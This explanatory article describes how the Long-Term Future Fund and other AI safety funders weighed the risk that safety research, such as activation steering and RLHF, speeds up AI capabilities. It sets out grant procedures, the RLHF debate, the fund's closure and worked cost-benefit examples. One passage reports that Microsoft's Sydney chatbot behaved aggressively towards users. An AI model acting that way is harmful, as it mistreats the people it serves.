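# How AI safety grantmakers weigh capabilities risk when funding individual projects

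## Capabilities risk and how the Long-Term Future Fund decides on grants

In AI research, *capabilities* are what a system can do, such as write working code, plan a project or hold a conversation. People who work on AI safety try to make sure that systems do these things without harming anyone. Safety work and capabilities work have different aims, but their methods overlap because a technique that gives people better control of a model often makes the model more useful too. A *capabilities externality* is an unintended increase in the power or market value of AI that results from safety work. *Capabilities risk* is the chance that a funded project speeds up AI capabilities enough to do harm.

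Activation steering is a good example. Before a language model produces a word, it turns text into large arrays of numbers, its internal activity. Researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as an angry one and a calm one, and subtract the calm prompt's activity from the angry prompt's. The result is a vector that corresponds roughly to anger. Adding it while the model runs makes the output angrier, and subtracting it makes the output calmer, without retraining the model. A safety researcher would like to use this method to reduce a model's tendency to deceive, while a company would like to use it to keep its customer-service bot polite. When Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explained a $40,000 grant to prepare such research for academic publication, they warned that better steering could make models more commercially viable and so hasten more capable ones. They had the same worry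 about RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs), a case that people in the field still dispute.

### Why a safety funder counts this as a cost

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, chiefly from AI, had less reason than most research funders to welcome a grant that also improved a product. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), which invited questions from the public, one fund manager put the chance of "doom" from AI at around 30 percent and gave a median estimate of about 15 years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work.

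Researchers do not know how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and if those beliefs are right, they have little time to find out. A discovery that brings such systems a month closer gives researchers a month less to do so. Another manager, new to the fund, wanted to pay for governance work that would allow more time for *alignment* research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Grants that sped up capabilities would take that time away again.

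Not all the managers fully accepted this. One was unsure whether slowing AI down helps at all, because computing power might keep accumulating during a pause and cause a jump in progress when the pause ends (an "overhang"). That manager guessed that most colleagues were less worried about this. Even the manager who made the bluntest remark in the session, a plea to rejected applicants not to go and work on capabilities at a leading AI lab, added in a footnote that they were "far from certain" that such work hastens catastrophe.

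EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023) lists helping to identify harmful projects among the jobs of the organisation that ran the LTFF. It also mentions the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each approve a project alone, the project goes ahead if any one of them likes it, and that funder may be the one who has most overrated it. The LTFF therefore could not reliably stop a project by refusing to fund it. Zhang had published examples of applications that looked good at first but that the fund turned down, often because of private information. Many of those projects later got money from other grantmakers or private donors.

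### What the fund paid for

The LTFF opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. Its money came partly from private donors and partly from Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 45 percent in 2022. Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while also working at Open Philanthropy. The two organisations began to separate in 2023, when Bergal planned to step down as chair and Open Philanthropy switched from direct grants to matching other people's donations two to one, up to $3.5 million.

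A group of *fund managers* decided where the money went. In mid-2023 there were four permanent managers (Bergal, Linchuan Zhang, Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh) and five guests. Nearly all were part-time, and many had day jobs working on AI safety or running related organisations. Parikh later said this was deliberate and that the fund relied on the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the sort of work they wanted grantees to do.

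Most of the money paid for people's time. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million funds about ten person-years of work. Logan Smith received $40,000 for each six months of research on the inner workings of language models. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, and Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent processors for a single paper. Five people led by Alexander Turner shared $115,411 for work on steering vectors, the technique described above. A few grants funded work other than research, such as Robert Miles's YouTube videos about AI safety.

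A $40,000 stipend is too small to pay for a large training run, so if a grant of that size speeds up AI, it will almost always be through an idea that better-funded people pick up or through the recipient's later career.

The Long-Term Future Fund publishes *payout reports*, which list its grants and give written reasons for some of them. The two latest full reports show the scale of its grantmaking. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers sixteen months, and the report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covers the next eleven.

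| | January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal and colleagues) | May 2023 to March 2024 (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Money paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate, leaving out desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The fund's acceptance rate halved, while its average grant hardly changed. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, as funding for this kind of work shrank. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending.

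### From application to decision

The fund first screened applications quickly. Between May 2023 and March 2024, it gave 153 of 825 applications a *desk rejection* at this stage, meaning it turned them down without a full evaluation.

The Long-Term Future Fund assigned each surviving application to one manager, called the principal investigator. That manager read it closely, often interviewed the applicant, and could look at the applicant's earlier work or consult references and outside experts. For example, for a grant on the security of new biotechnology, Zhang asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the reasoning with a second specialist outside academia. The investigator wrote a short summary and scored the application. Other managers could then read the summary and vote.

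An application was funded if its score cleared the *funding bar*, which depended on how much money the fund had. The bar went up at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants they had already made that year. By mid-2023 they had also put on hold the weakest 40 percent or so of the applications that cleared it. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to its early-2023 level by the time of the next report. So a project with a real but modest capabilities risk might be funded at one time and rejected at another, even if nobody's assessment of the risk had changed.

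A grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people entering the field, went through the whole procedure. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers examined it in detail and doubted that it met the bar. The managers then voted to approve it, as the fund tends to when one manager is very excited about a grant.

Accounts from September 2023 differ slightly on how many Long-Term Future Fund managers evaluated each application. One manager wrote that a single manager evaluated "the vast majority of grants" and the chair then gave them a sanity check. When asked directly how many evaluators rate an application, the fund said two or three. According to a further comment, based on personal observation, the number rises for applications close to the bar and for those that are a "bigger deal" to get right, because they are larger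 or could do more good or more damage.

The accounts may differ less than they seem to, since one manager plus the chair makes two people. But a chair who checks a colleague's summary does less than a second evaluator who starts from the application, and that difference matters for capabilities risk. Extra reviewers join only after someone has noticed that a project could do damage. If the first manager does not see how a control technique might help a product team, the ordinary procedure does not require anyone to consider it. The manager who gave the first account also said that the fund had been too swamped for much discussion, and that disagreements therefore had few chances to surface. According to another answer, managers tended to disagree about grants with both a high upside and a high downside.

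The workload explains a good deal of this. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Bergal reported that the fund had gone from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. One manager estimated that it was then handling about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Bergal described the fund's culture as having changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

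### Closure and succession

The LTFF no longer takes applications or donations. Before it closed, EA Funds had moved from Effective Ventures, a charity that was winding down, to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), with a target merger date of 1 July 2025. Parikh, who led the LTFF by then, announced its closure on 11 August 2026 in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He wrote that other funders now make many of the kinds of grants the LTFF was set up to make, and that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. He also described friction with CEA over grants that carried legal or reputational risk, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, and said he had been adjusting what he would consider to fit CEA's constraints. He did not give capabilities risk as a reason for the closure.

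The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Roughly $0.9 million went to seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team under Lowe Lundin and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The LTFF's managers kept control of the other $2.8 million for existing applicants and for Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka runs. The LTFF was to contribute about $2 million to the platform's first round, which has since been decided.

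On Lightcone Commons, independent evaluators rank projects and funders choose which evaluators to follow. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, the application form has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics. None of these covers what could go wrong. An evaluator who thinks a project will mostly help AI companies can argue against it in front of everyone, which has some value, but no evaluator or funder can block a grant that another funder wants to make. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies in full, because one funder who underestimates a project's risks can fund it even if everyone else objects.

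It is too early to judge the LTFF's successor, the Risks and Resilience Fund. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it will not carry over its old assessment of the LTFF to the new fund, which it expects to evaluate in early 2027. The new team has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, with representative write-ups of what it funded and why.

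### What outsiders can see

There is little public record of the LTFF's reasoning, especially where capabilities risk would be most apparent. The latest full payout report only runs to March 2024, more than two years before the fund closed.

The largest gap in the public record is rejected applications. The fund's managers have said they rarely gave feedback to rejected applicants, and one pointed out that publicly criticizing a specific application could look like "punching down". If the managers turned down a dozen projects because the work would have helped AI companies more than it helped safety, an outsider would have almost no way to know. Outsiders can see only the projects that were funded, where either nobody raised this concern or the managers decided to fund the work despite it.

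Some approved grants are missing as well. In the period to April 2023, 52 grantees who received $1.41 million in total asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant, and 13 who received about $530,000 in total did so in the following eleven months. Another 25 asked for anonymity. Zhang suspected that some found having a public funder annoying. But one original purpose of private grants was to let people work on information that would be dangerous if it spread, so risky grants are probably overrepresented among the missing ones.

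For most of the other grants, the only public information is a name, a sum and a line of description. Zhang and colleagues chose seven of their 141 grants for longer write-ups because these seemed interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work. Only the write-up on activation steering discusses capabilities risk. Several of the others had little reason to, since a master's degree or a YouTube channel is unlikely to speed up AI much. The reason for leaving it out is less clear for Clymer's project, which tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks still follow them on hard ones. A model that does this reliably is a better product as well as a safer one. The write-up describes the project as cheap and tractable but does not mention that the work could also make models more capable products.

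Even write-ups of activation steering grants did not always discuss capabilities risk. In the previous payout report, Habryka explained a $220,000 grant to Turner, whose earlier work on steering vectors the fund had also paid for. He called that work an "obvious thing to try that could maybe help" and wanted to see the field saturated with it. He did not discuss its possible effect on capabilities, but he also said he had no space to explain his views in depth, so the omission is weak evidence about what he thought. Zhang wrote of the later steering grant that he and other managers had "frequently" found it hard to decide on useful safety work with capabilities externalities. Only one write-up in seven discusses the issue, so much of that deliberation must have taken place in private.

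## Estimating how much a project would advance AI capabilities

An evaluator assessing a $40,000 application cannot measure how far the work would advance AI. The LTFF managers' public remarks suggest three things to check instead: whether the work differs from ordinary machine learning research, what kind of safety research it is, and whether similar work has sped up AI progress before.

Most of the evidence about a project's capabilities risk is public, and Linchuan Zhang wrote in 2023 that private information usually doesn't help much in assessing such risks. A reference can reveal that an applicant faked data, but judging whether a new training method would help an AI company requires understanding the method. Zhang mostly left alignment applications to colleagues with more technical knowledge.

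### Telling safety research from ordinary machine learning

Linchuan Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) describes a rejected application with "a lot of buzzwords" and a few endorsements from people in the community. After reading carefully about the work and discussing it, Zhang and colleagues could not tell how it differed from other capabilities research. Zhang altered details in some of the published examples and merged others, so this one may combine several applications.

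The managers looked for a difference, and when they found none, they no longer gave the applicant the benefit of the doubt. They did not need to show that the project would do harm. The endorsements didn't settle the matter, because a person can vouch for an applicant's talent and sincerity without having thought about who else would use the results.

Evidence that a project makes a model safer is not enough to distinguish it from capabilities work, because advances in general capabilities often make models safer too. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, gives the example of language models that get better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers as they become more capable. A stronger case for a project names a danger that would remain if the model became better at its tasks, and explains how the project would reduce it. Deception is such a danger,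 since a more capable model may deceive people more skilfully.

Some researchers have tried to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities. They collect many models' scores on standard capability tests and use principal component analysis to combine them into a single capabilities score for each model, using the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. They then calculate the correlation between this score and the models' results on a safety test. If the correlation is close to one, AI companies will probably improve the safety result anyway by making their models more capable. But the correlation depends on which models and tests the researchers choose, and it doesn't show that work on one causes progress on the other. A proposed new technique also has no scores yet.

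An outside specialist can sometimes help. In another of Zhang's examples, an academic proposed what sounded like a promising new approach to preventing an existential catastrophe, in a field that none of the managers knew. A respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that the approach was a common line of inquiry there. Zhang later called this a problem of character more than competence, because the applicant had presented routine work as new.

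### Why some kinds of safety research carry more risk

*Prosaic alignment* is safety research on present-day machine learning methods, as opposed to theory or new designs. Zhang expected it to have more capabilities externalities than other research agendas "under most worldviews". Companies can more easily use a technique for changing how current language models behave than a proof about idealised agents, because the technique applies to the kind of model they already build.

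Zhang wrote that the LTFF's managers were on average more optimistic about prosaic alignment than the typical reader of LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the public argument about AI safety. This held when Zhang gave more weight to the managers who voted on more alignment grants. Zhang also thought the managers' views were in line with those of working safety researchers, but this is weak reassurance because the two groups overlapped, with many of the managers working in the field themselves.

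Someone can be optimistic about a method and still think it risks advancing capabilities. For example, they may believe both that prosaic alignment is the best hope for safety and that companies will profit from nearly all of it.

Prosaic projects also differ greatly in how much they advance capabilities. Some researchers argue that transparency (working out what happens inside a model), anomaly detection and the search for hidden triggers planted in a model have little effect on general capabilities, because they don't raise accuracy on ordinary tasks. They say the same of most work on robustness, which tries to keep a model reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Others reply that any robustness method that works in practice makes products more valuable.

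The two sides are partly using different definitions of a capabilities advance. A tool that detects strange behaviour seems to carry almost no risk if only the power of AI counts, but if market value counts too, nearly all successful practical safety work carries some. One defender of the narrow definition accepted that safety makes AI easier to sell, and that safer systems could therefore bring danger sooner, but considered this effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work.

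Some people see certain kinds of capabilities progress as a benefit. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* cites well-known figures in the field who favour speeding up the abilities AI would need to help with alignment research. An evaluator who agrees with them has to ask which abilities a project would improve, because not every advance would count against it.

### The dispute over RLHF

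RLHF is the best-documented case of safety research that may have sped up AI progress, and well-informed people still disagree about its effect. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people can't easily judge. The essay appeared two months after ChatGPT's release, and Oliver Habryka of the LTFF challenged it in the comments.

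Habryka thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model it grew out of. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion in extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano answered that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, works nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy for the public to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a version trained on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect.

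Habryka then guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, that it could swing by about half from year to year, and that about half of the swing depended on how particular products did. By that estimate, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products, and the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT was 8 to 20 percent of it. Christiano had called the $10 billion figure unreasonable because he was thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Once he understood Habryka's broader definition, he said he would probably agree that investment had increased by 2 to 5 percent.

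They still disagreed about how much the money sped up AI. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought this money would go more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI investment does, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

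Their estimates for ChatGPT differed by about a factor of five, which is quite close for guesses of this sort. They disagreed much more about RLHF itself. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's range implies four to eight weeks of acceleration, while Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without it. In a footnote added later to the essay, Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

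OpenAI had released two similar models that gave some evidence on whether RLHF made the difference. It trained the first to imitate answers that people had rated highly and the later one with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed the RLHF model was a real but modest improvement. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed other things between the two, so the improvement may not all be due to RLHF.

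In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved aggressively towards users. Habryka drew on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the system, so the episode is weak evidence at best.

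One commenter guessed that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a product largely by how bad its worst answers are. This would make both men partly right. If the guess is right, an evaluator who checks only whether a safety method raises average test scores will miss the effect that matters most commercially.

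They also argued about what would have happened without the research. Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. Habryka replied that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own version by the time of ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. He also recalled that supporters of RLHF used to tell him the work might well not happen without them.

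If companies would have invented a method a year later anyway, an evaluator should count one extra year of commercial use and one extra year of safety benefits from the grant. An applicant can't use the later invention to discount the harm without also discounting the benefit. Christiano's position was consistent because he claimed only that an earlier start was useful. But he conceded that the early start had helped less than he hoped. He had expected the more ambitious follow-up methods to work on fairly small models, and underestimated the size they needed by a factor of about 100.

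### Where earlier advances came from

In 2023, LTFF manager Lawrence Chan told a sceptical donor that when people from the safety community had advanced capabilities, the "overwhelming majority" of the advances came from people who were trying to do that. GPT-3, for example, was not a by-product of alignment research. The only exception he could think of was a few people who had started applied work on RLHF. Chan worked at ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and had recently assessed more AI safety applications than any other LTFF manager.

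Zhang largely agreed. Zhang's worst examples were mostly not technical safety research. One was the founding of DeepMind by people worried about AI safety, who met their first funder through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Among technical work, Zhang considered RLHF the strongest candidate and had a similar worry about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles. Christiano also thought that safety-minded people could be criticized more seriously for helping to train language models than for RLHF.

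Christiano argued that spillovers should generally be small because safety researchers are a small share of the field and, unlike many other people, are not trying to speed it up. Chan similarly guessed that targeted research is about ten times as effective as incidentally related work.

Chan's account of where past advances came from is a good reason to start from a low estimate for a typical technical project, but it doesn't show how often a safety project produces an advance, which is what an evaluator needs to know. Safety research was a tiny field for most of the period, so it could hardly have produced many advances even if its projects often led to them. A single spillover as large as Habryka believed RLHF to be could also outweigh a great many harmless grants.

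Chan's observation suggests looking more closely at people's careers. If most of the damage came from people who chose to work on capabilities, then a grant that trains a newcomer may carry more risk than a grant for a particular experiment. One participant from the fund expected skill-building grants to be riskier than grants to people who could already get a job at a company like Anthropic but chose not to, but still wanted to fund skill-building.

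### Written tests at other funders

The LTFF relied on its managers to judge each case. Some other funders publish rules that applicants can read in advance, but few of those rules deal directly with capabilities.

The closest thing to a real test comes from a $20 million call for safety research that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a related foundation. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A forum announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* (2023), described this exclusion as putting research with high capabilities externalities "explicitly out of scope".

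That reading is too generous, because the rule excludes only projects that try to make a system safer by making it better at everything. It does not exclude a project that improves safety by other means and also makes AI more powerful. One reader of the announcement objected that the rule might still admit work that makes a model more aware of its own situation, or tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

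The rest of the call supports the objection. NSF invited methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic", which could describe activation steering. It also wanted deployable results that apply to state-of-the-art systems. Each proposal had to include four sections, covering the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the plan's validation, and NSF returned proposals without review if any section was missing. None of the four concerned possible benefits to capabilities. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch the reviews, but NSF made the decisions. NSF put $10.9 million into the first round, and the call is now closed.

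The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, gives researchers free time on a cluster of 256 processors. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists the topics it favours and says that others may qualify with "appropriate justification of the impact on ML safety". An applicant can provide this justification without mentioning the project's effect on capabilities. CAIS has supported work on a large dataset of insecure code for research on finding software vulnerabilities with deep learning, an ability that helps attackers as well as defenders. New outside users must now already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, another funder, so Schmidt Sciences does much of the screening.

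The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered prizes for new ways to measure AI safety. The center's *$250K in Prizes* says that if an entry deals with a dangerous capability, the organisers will decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether to publish the dataset. That is a sensible precaution against dangerous material, but it doesn't address the risk that a harmless-looking benchmark gives developers a target and helps them improve their products.

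Some criteria may even favour riskier projects. *Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, lists "simplicity and generality" among its selection criteria, including how easy a method is to implement and reproduce. These qualities make a safety method easier to put into practice, but they would also let a product team copy it quickly.

A strict rule against funding anything that could teach developers about capabilities would exclude some useful safety research. For example, Open Philanthropy sought better ways to measure what AI systems can do, and pointed out that researchers don't yet understand how much a finished model improves with further training or added tools. Studying this would show governments how dangerous a model could become after release, but it would also show developers which improvements work best.

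Manifund, a platform where donors fund individual projects, was sceptical of heavy screening of any kind. In the comments on Zhang's examples, Austin Chen of Manifund wrote that it had consulted the LTFF or another funder on about two of its 20 or so grants. He compared grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where one huge success pays for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that a bad grant can do damage, whereas an investor can lose only the money invested.

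Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them yields a net gain of 600, so screening hardly matters and might remove the one great success. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each. Funding all of them yields a net loss of 1,000, so careful screening is essential. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm. For technical safety research, whether this is true depends a good deal on who is right about RLHF.

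Funders can't easily use each other's estimates either. Zhang thought they should share what they learn about an applicant's character, or an expert's view of a field that the other funder doesn't know. But Zhang didn't think they should share that a proposal fell short of one funder's bar, and expected other AI safety funders to judge published technical work for themselves. Other funders would therefore often not hear about a manager's suspicion that a proposal was really capabilities research.

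### A sample proposal

Suppose a researcher asks for six months' pay to train a language model to detect when a long task is beyond its abilities, and to stop and request help from a person. She will measure how often the model stops before it makes a damaging mistake.

NSF's exclusion rightly would not apply to this proposal, because the gain in safety doesn't come from higher accuracy on standard tasks, and NSF counts "reliability amid uncertainty" as part of safety. The exclusion would rightly apply if she instead proposed to train the model on more programming problems, arguing that a better programmer makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

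Yet a company that sells AI programmers would value the original project highly, because a model that asks for help after ten minutes gets more work done than one that spends all night on the wrong approach. An evaluator who went through the LTFF managers' concerns would probably notice this. The project addresses a real danger that could persist in more capable models, which distinguishes it from routine product work. But it is prosaic research on current systems, and a product team could copy it quickly. As with RLHF, the main commercial benefit might be fewer bad outcomes, which an average test score would not show.

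The evaluator would then have to guess how soon companies would do the same work without the applicant. If they would do it within a month, the grant can't do much to speed up AI or improve safety. If they would take two years, both effects could be substantial.

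## Deciding whether to fund a project that carries the risk

When Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid asked the LTFF for $40,000, the main results of their research on activation steering were already public on LessWrong. They wanted outside writers to help turn those posts into an academic paper. The fund agreed and paid them through FAR AI, a research nonprofit.

Zhang and colleagues thought that the research was good and that academic critics would make the field more rigorous. A paper might persuade mainstream machine learning researchers to work on alignment. If hired writers could do this job well, other safety researchers could publish more without taking up senior people's time. The managers weighed these benefits against their worry about the commercial value of better steering. Zhang guessed that they had made the right call, but wrote that getting such decisions right was "still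 a work in progress".

The earlier posts are probably the best argument for the grant, although Zhang mentioned them only as background, because a company that wanted to try steering could already do so. But the paper was meant to reach people who didn't read LessWrong, including mainstream machine learning researchers, many of whom work on products. A wider readership would increase both the good the paper could do for safety and the chance that someone would use the method commercially.

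The LTFF had already spent much more on results of this kind, through its grants to Alexander Turner and his team. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka disagreed with most of Turner's choices of research direction, but he called the grants "probably among the best" the fund had made in recent years because Turner kept finding more in those directions than Habryka expected. He thought it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could predict.

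Habryka's write-up left out capabilities risk, so the fund's only published discussion of that risk for steering is about the smaller grant. The fund made that grant when the method was already public and refusing it could prevent very little. A grant that helps people develop a new method deserves more scrutiny than one made after the method is public.

The two managers also valued academic publication differently. Habryka regretted the "overly academic/formal presentation" of Turner's earlier theorems about why AI systems might seek power, because it led people to read too much into the results. Academic publication was much of Zhang's reason for paying Thiergart and MacDiarmid. Two managers could therefore disagree about a grant like this one even if they agreed on its capabilities risk.

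### Setting benefit against harm

In 2023 a potential donor wrote that they would give the LTFF $300,000 to $400,000 if they weren't worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. Zhang declined to promise that the money would do good. He doubted that anyone could find a project aimed at the long-term future with much more than a 60 or 70 percent chance of helping, though he thought somewhat safer options might exist for a donor willing to give up more than 99.9 percent of the expected benefit.

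Zhang answered by considering many grants together, treating each as a toss of a slightly biased coin. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, and each has a 60 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 40 percent chance of doing one unit of harm. The fund has about a 97 percent chance of doing more good than harm if the results are independent, but only a 60 percent chance if all 100 grants depend on the same assumption.

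Zhang pointed out that real grants share assumptions, and that one very bad grant could cancel out all the good ones. Capabilities risk clearly raises both problems. Habryka wanted to see much more work on steering, but if steering turns out to help companies more than it helps safety, every steering grant was a mistake.

Lawrence Chan guesses that targeted research is about ten times as effective as incidentally related research. By that estimate, a $40,000 safety grant advances capabilities about as much as $4,000 spent on capabilities directly, which suggests that the harm from a typical grant is small. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose that 1,000 people do safety research at $100,000 a year each and that companies spend $10 billion a year on capabilities research. All of that safety research would then advance capabilities about as much as $10 million of direct spending,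 or 0.1% of what the companies spend.

The grant pays for 0.4 years of one researcher's work on safety. It also adds the equivalent of $4,000 to capabilities research, which is 0.00004 percent of a year's spending and brings powerful AI forward by about 13 seconds. The 1,000 safety researchers would together have done 0.0004 years of work in that time. The grant therefore adds a thousand times as much safety research as it loses.

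Chan's factor of ten accounts for only part of that result, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from the difference in spending between the two fields. Even if the safety grant advanced capabilities as much as an equally large capabilities grant, it would still add 100 times as much safety research as it took away. Chan similarly said that there are now so many capabilities researchers that people easily overestimate the effect of one or two prominent ones.

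The calculation assumes that progress is proportional to spending. That is reasonable for ordinary research, and Chan limited his guess to work that isn't foundational. But the assumption fails when thousands of better-funded people adopt a method, as they did with RLHF, whose effect on AI progress is still disputed. In the example, the grant's harms equal its benefits if it brings powerful AI forward by three and a half hours on average, which is about the same as a one-in-fifty chance of bringing it forward by a week. Most small projects surely fall far below that, but a new and easily copied way to control language models might not.

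It also assumes that lost time matters only because of the safety research people would have done in it, and that every year of research is equally useful. If the last months before powerful AI are especially valuable, because researchers can then study systems much like the dangerous ones, a small acceleration does more harm.

Another participant in the 2023 discussion listed ways a promising alignment grant could backfire, such as making models safe enough that companies feel free to push capabilities further than they otherwise would. This person still favoured funding such research, arguing that without it capabilities would almost certainly outpace safety. They thought safety research might bring a misaligned system sooner, but found it hard to see how it would make one more likely to be built eventually. This is a good defence of safety research as a whole, but it is less useful to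 a manager choosing between two safety projects, who can often get similar benefits from the less risky one.

Chan made his guess in 2023. As of late 2026, better algorithms drive much of the growth in AI capabilities, and the leading companies' own AI agents do some of their research. These changes probably make companies more likely to pick up a useful safety technique than they were in 2023, though this is an inference. A good idea is worth more when progress depends more on algorithms, and a company with research agents can easily test published methods that its staff would never have found time for.

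AI companies are also more likely to discover a technique themselves, which reduces the difference a grant makes. There were signs of this even in 2023, when researchers funded by the LTFF and a team at Anthropic published similar work on sparse autoencoders at around the same time. Sparse autoencoders separate a model's internal activity into more understandable parts. A company that would soon have found a technique anyway gains little from the grant, but the grant may still improve safety if the company wouldn't have looked for safety uses.

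On balance, the factor of ten is a less useful guide than it used to be. A manager in 2026 would do better to ask how likely companies are to adopt the method and how much sooner the grant would get it to them.

### What it costs to screen out harmful projects

Austin Chen's comparison of grantmaking to investing in young companies works only if a failed grant loses only the money. In the comments on Linch Zhang's examples of rejected applications, Jeff Kaufman described failures that would also do harm, such as paying for public outreach by someone "combative and unconvincing" or supporting a person who acts alone and carelessly with dangerous information.

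Chen agreed that this mattered but doubted it should carry much weight. A grantmaker can use his two imaginary sets of 100 projects to calculate how accurate a screen has to be. Suppose careful evaluation removes half the harm but also wrongly rejects some of the best projects.

| | One project at +1,000, four at −100, the rest at zero | Two projects at +1,000, three at −1,000, the rest at zero |
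|---|---|---|
| Total if the funder pays for everything | +600 | −1,000 |
| Total if the screen rejects no good projects | +800 | +500 |
| Screening beats funding everything if it loses | less than 20% of the benefit | less than 75% of the benefit |
| Screening beats funding nothing if it loses | less than 80% of the benefit | less than 25% of the benefit |

In the first set, the screen prevents 200 units of harm and puts 1,000 units of benefit at risk, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of rejecting the one great project is below 20 percent. In the second, it prevents 1,500 units of harm and puts 2,000 units of benefit at risk, so it is worthwhile even if it loses nearly three quarters of the benefit.

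But screening projects can be better than funding all of them and still be worse than closing down. This is true for a funder who faces the second set and loses half of the benefit.

There is a little evidence on how often careful funders reject good projects. Chen gave the example of Manifold, the forecasting site he helped build. It looked "pretty sketchy" when it first applied for grants, and two funders turned it down. The LTFF gave it $200,000 in 2022, but by June 2023 Zhang, who had recommended that grant, was unsure how much good it had done. In another case, Zhang was still looking into some mildly worrying signs about an applicant when he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. He later became fairly sure that none of his worries had come true, and called this a good example of how too much caution can do harm.

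Neither case involved capabilities risk, where good projects are probably harder to separate from bad ones. A manager who rejects applicants for faking data will lose few valuable projects, because such people rarely do valuable research. But a safety method can't make companies' models safer unless companies can use it, so rejecting methods because companies could easily use them will exclude many valuable projects.

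Also, accepting more bad projects may not bring in more good ones. In September 2023, Zhang guessed that two other funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the defunct Future Fund, had made more very bad grants than the LTFF without much sign of more very good ones. He was comparing rivals with his own fund, and said that he knew less about the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

A modest capabilities risk should matter most for applications near the funding bar, where a small expected harm can change the decision. The Long-Term Future Fund published nine fictionalized examples of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One was $65,000 for a benchmark of goal-directed behaviour in language models, and such a benchmark could also be useful to a company building AI agents. The examples describe each project and the applicant's record, but none mentions capabilities risk. The fund wrote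 them to attract donations, so the managers may have discussed the risk in the real cases and left it out of the published versions.

### When fund managers disagree

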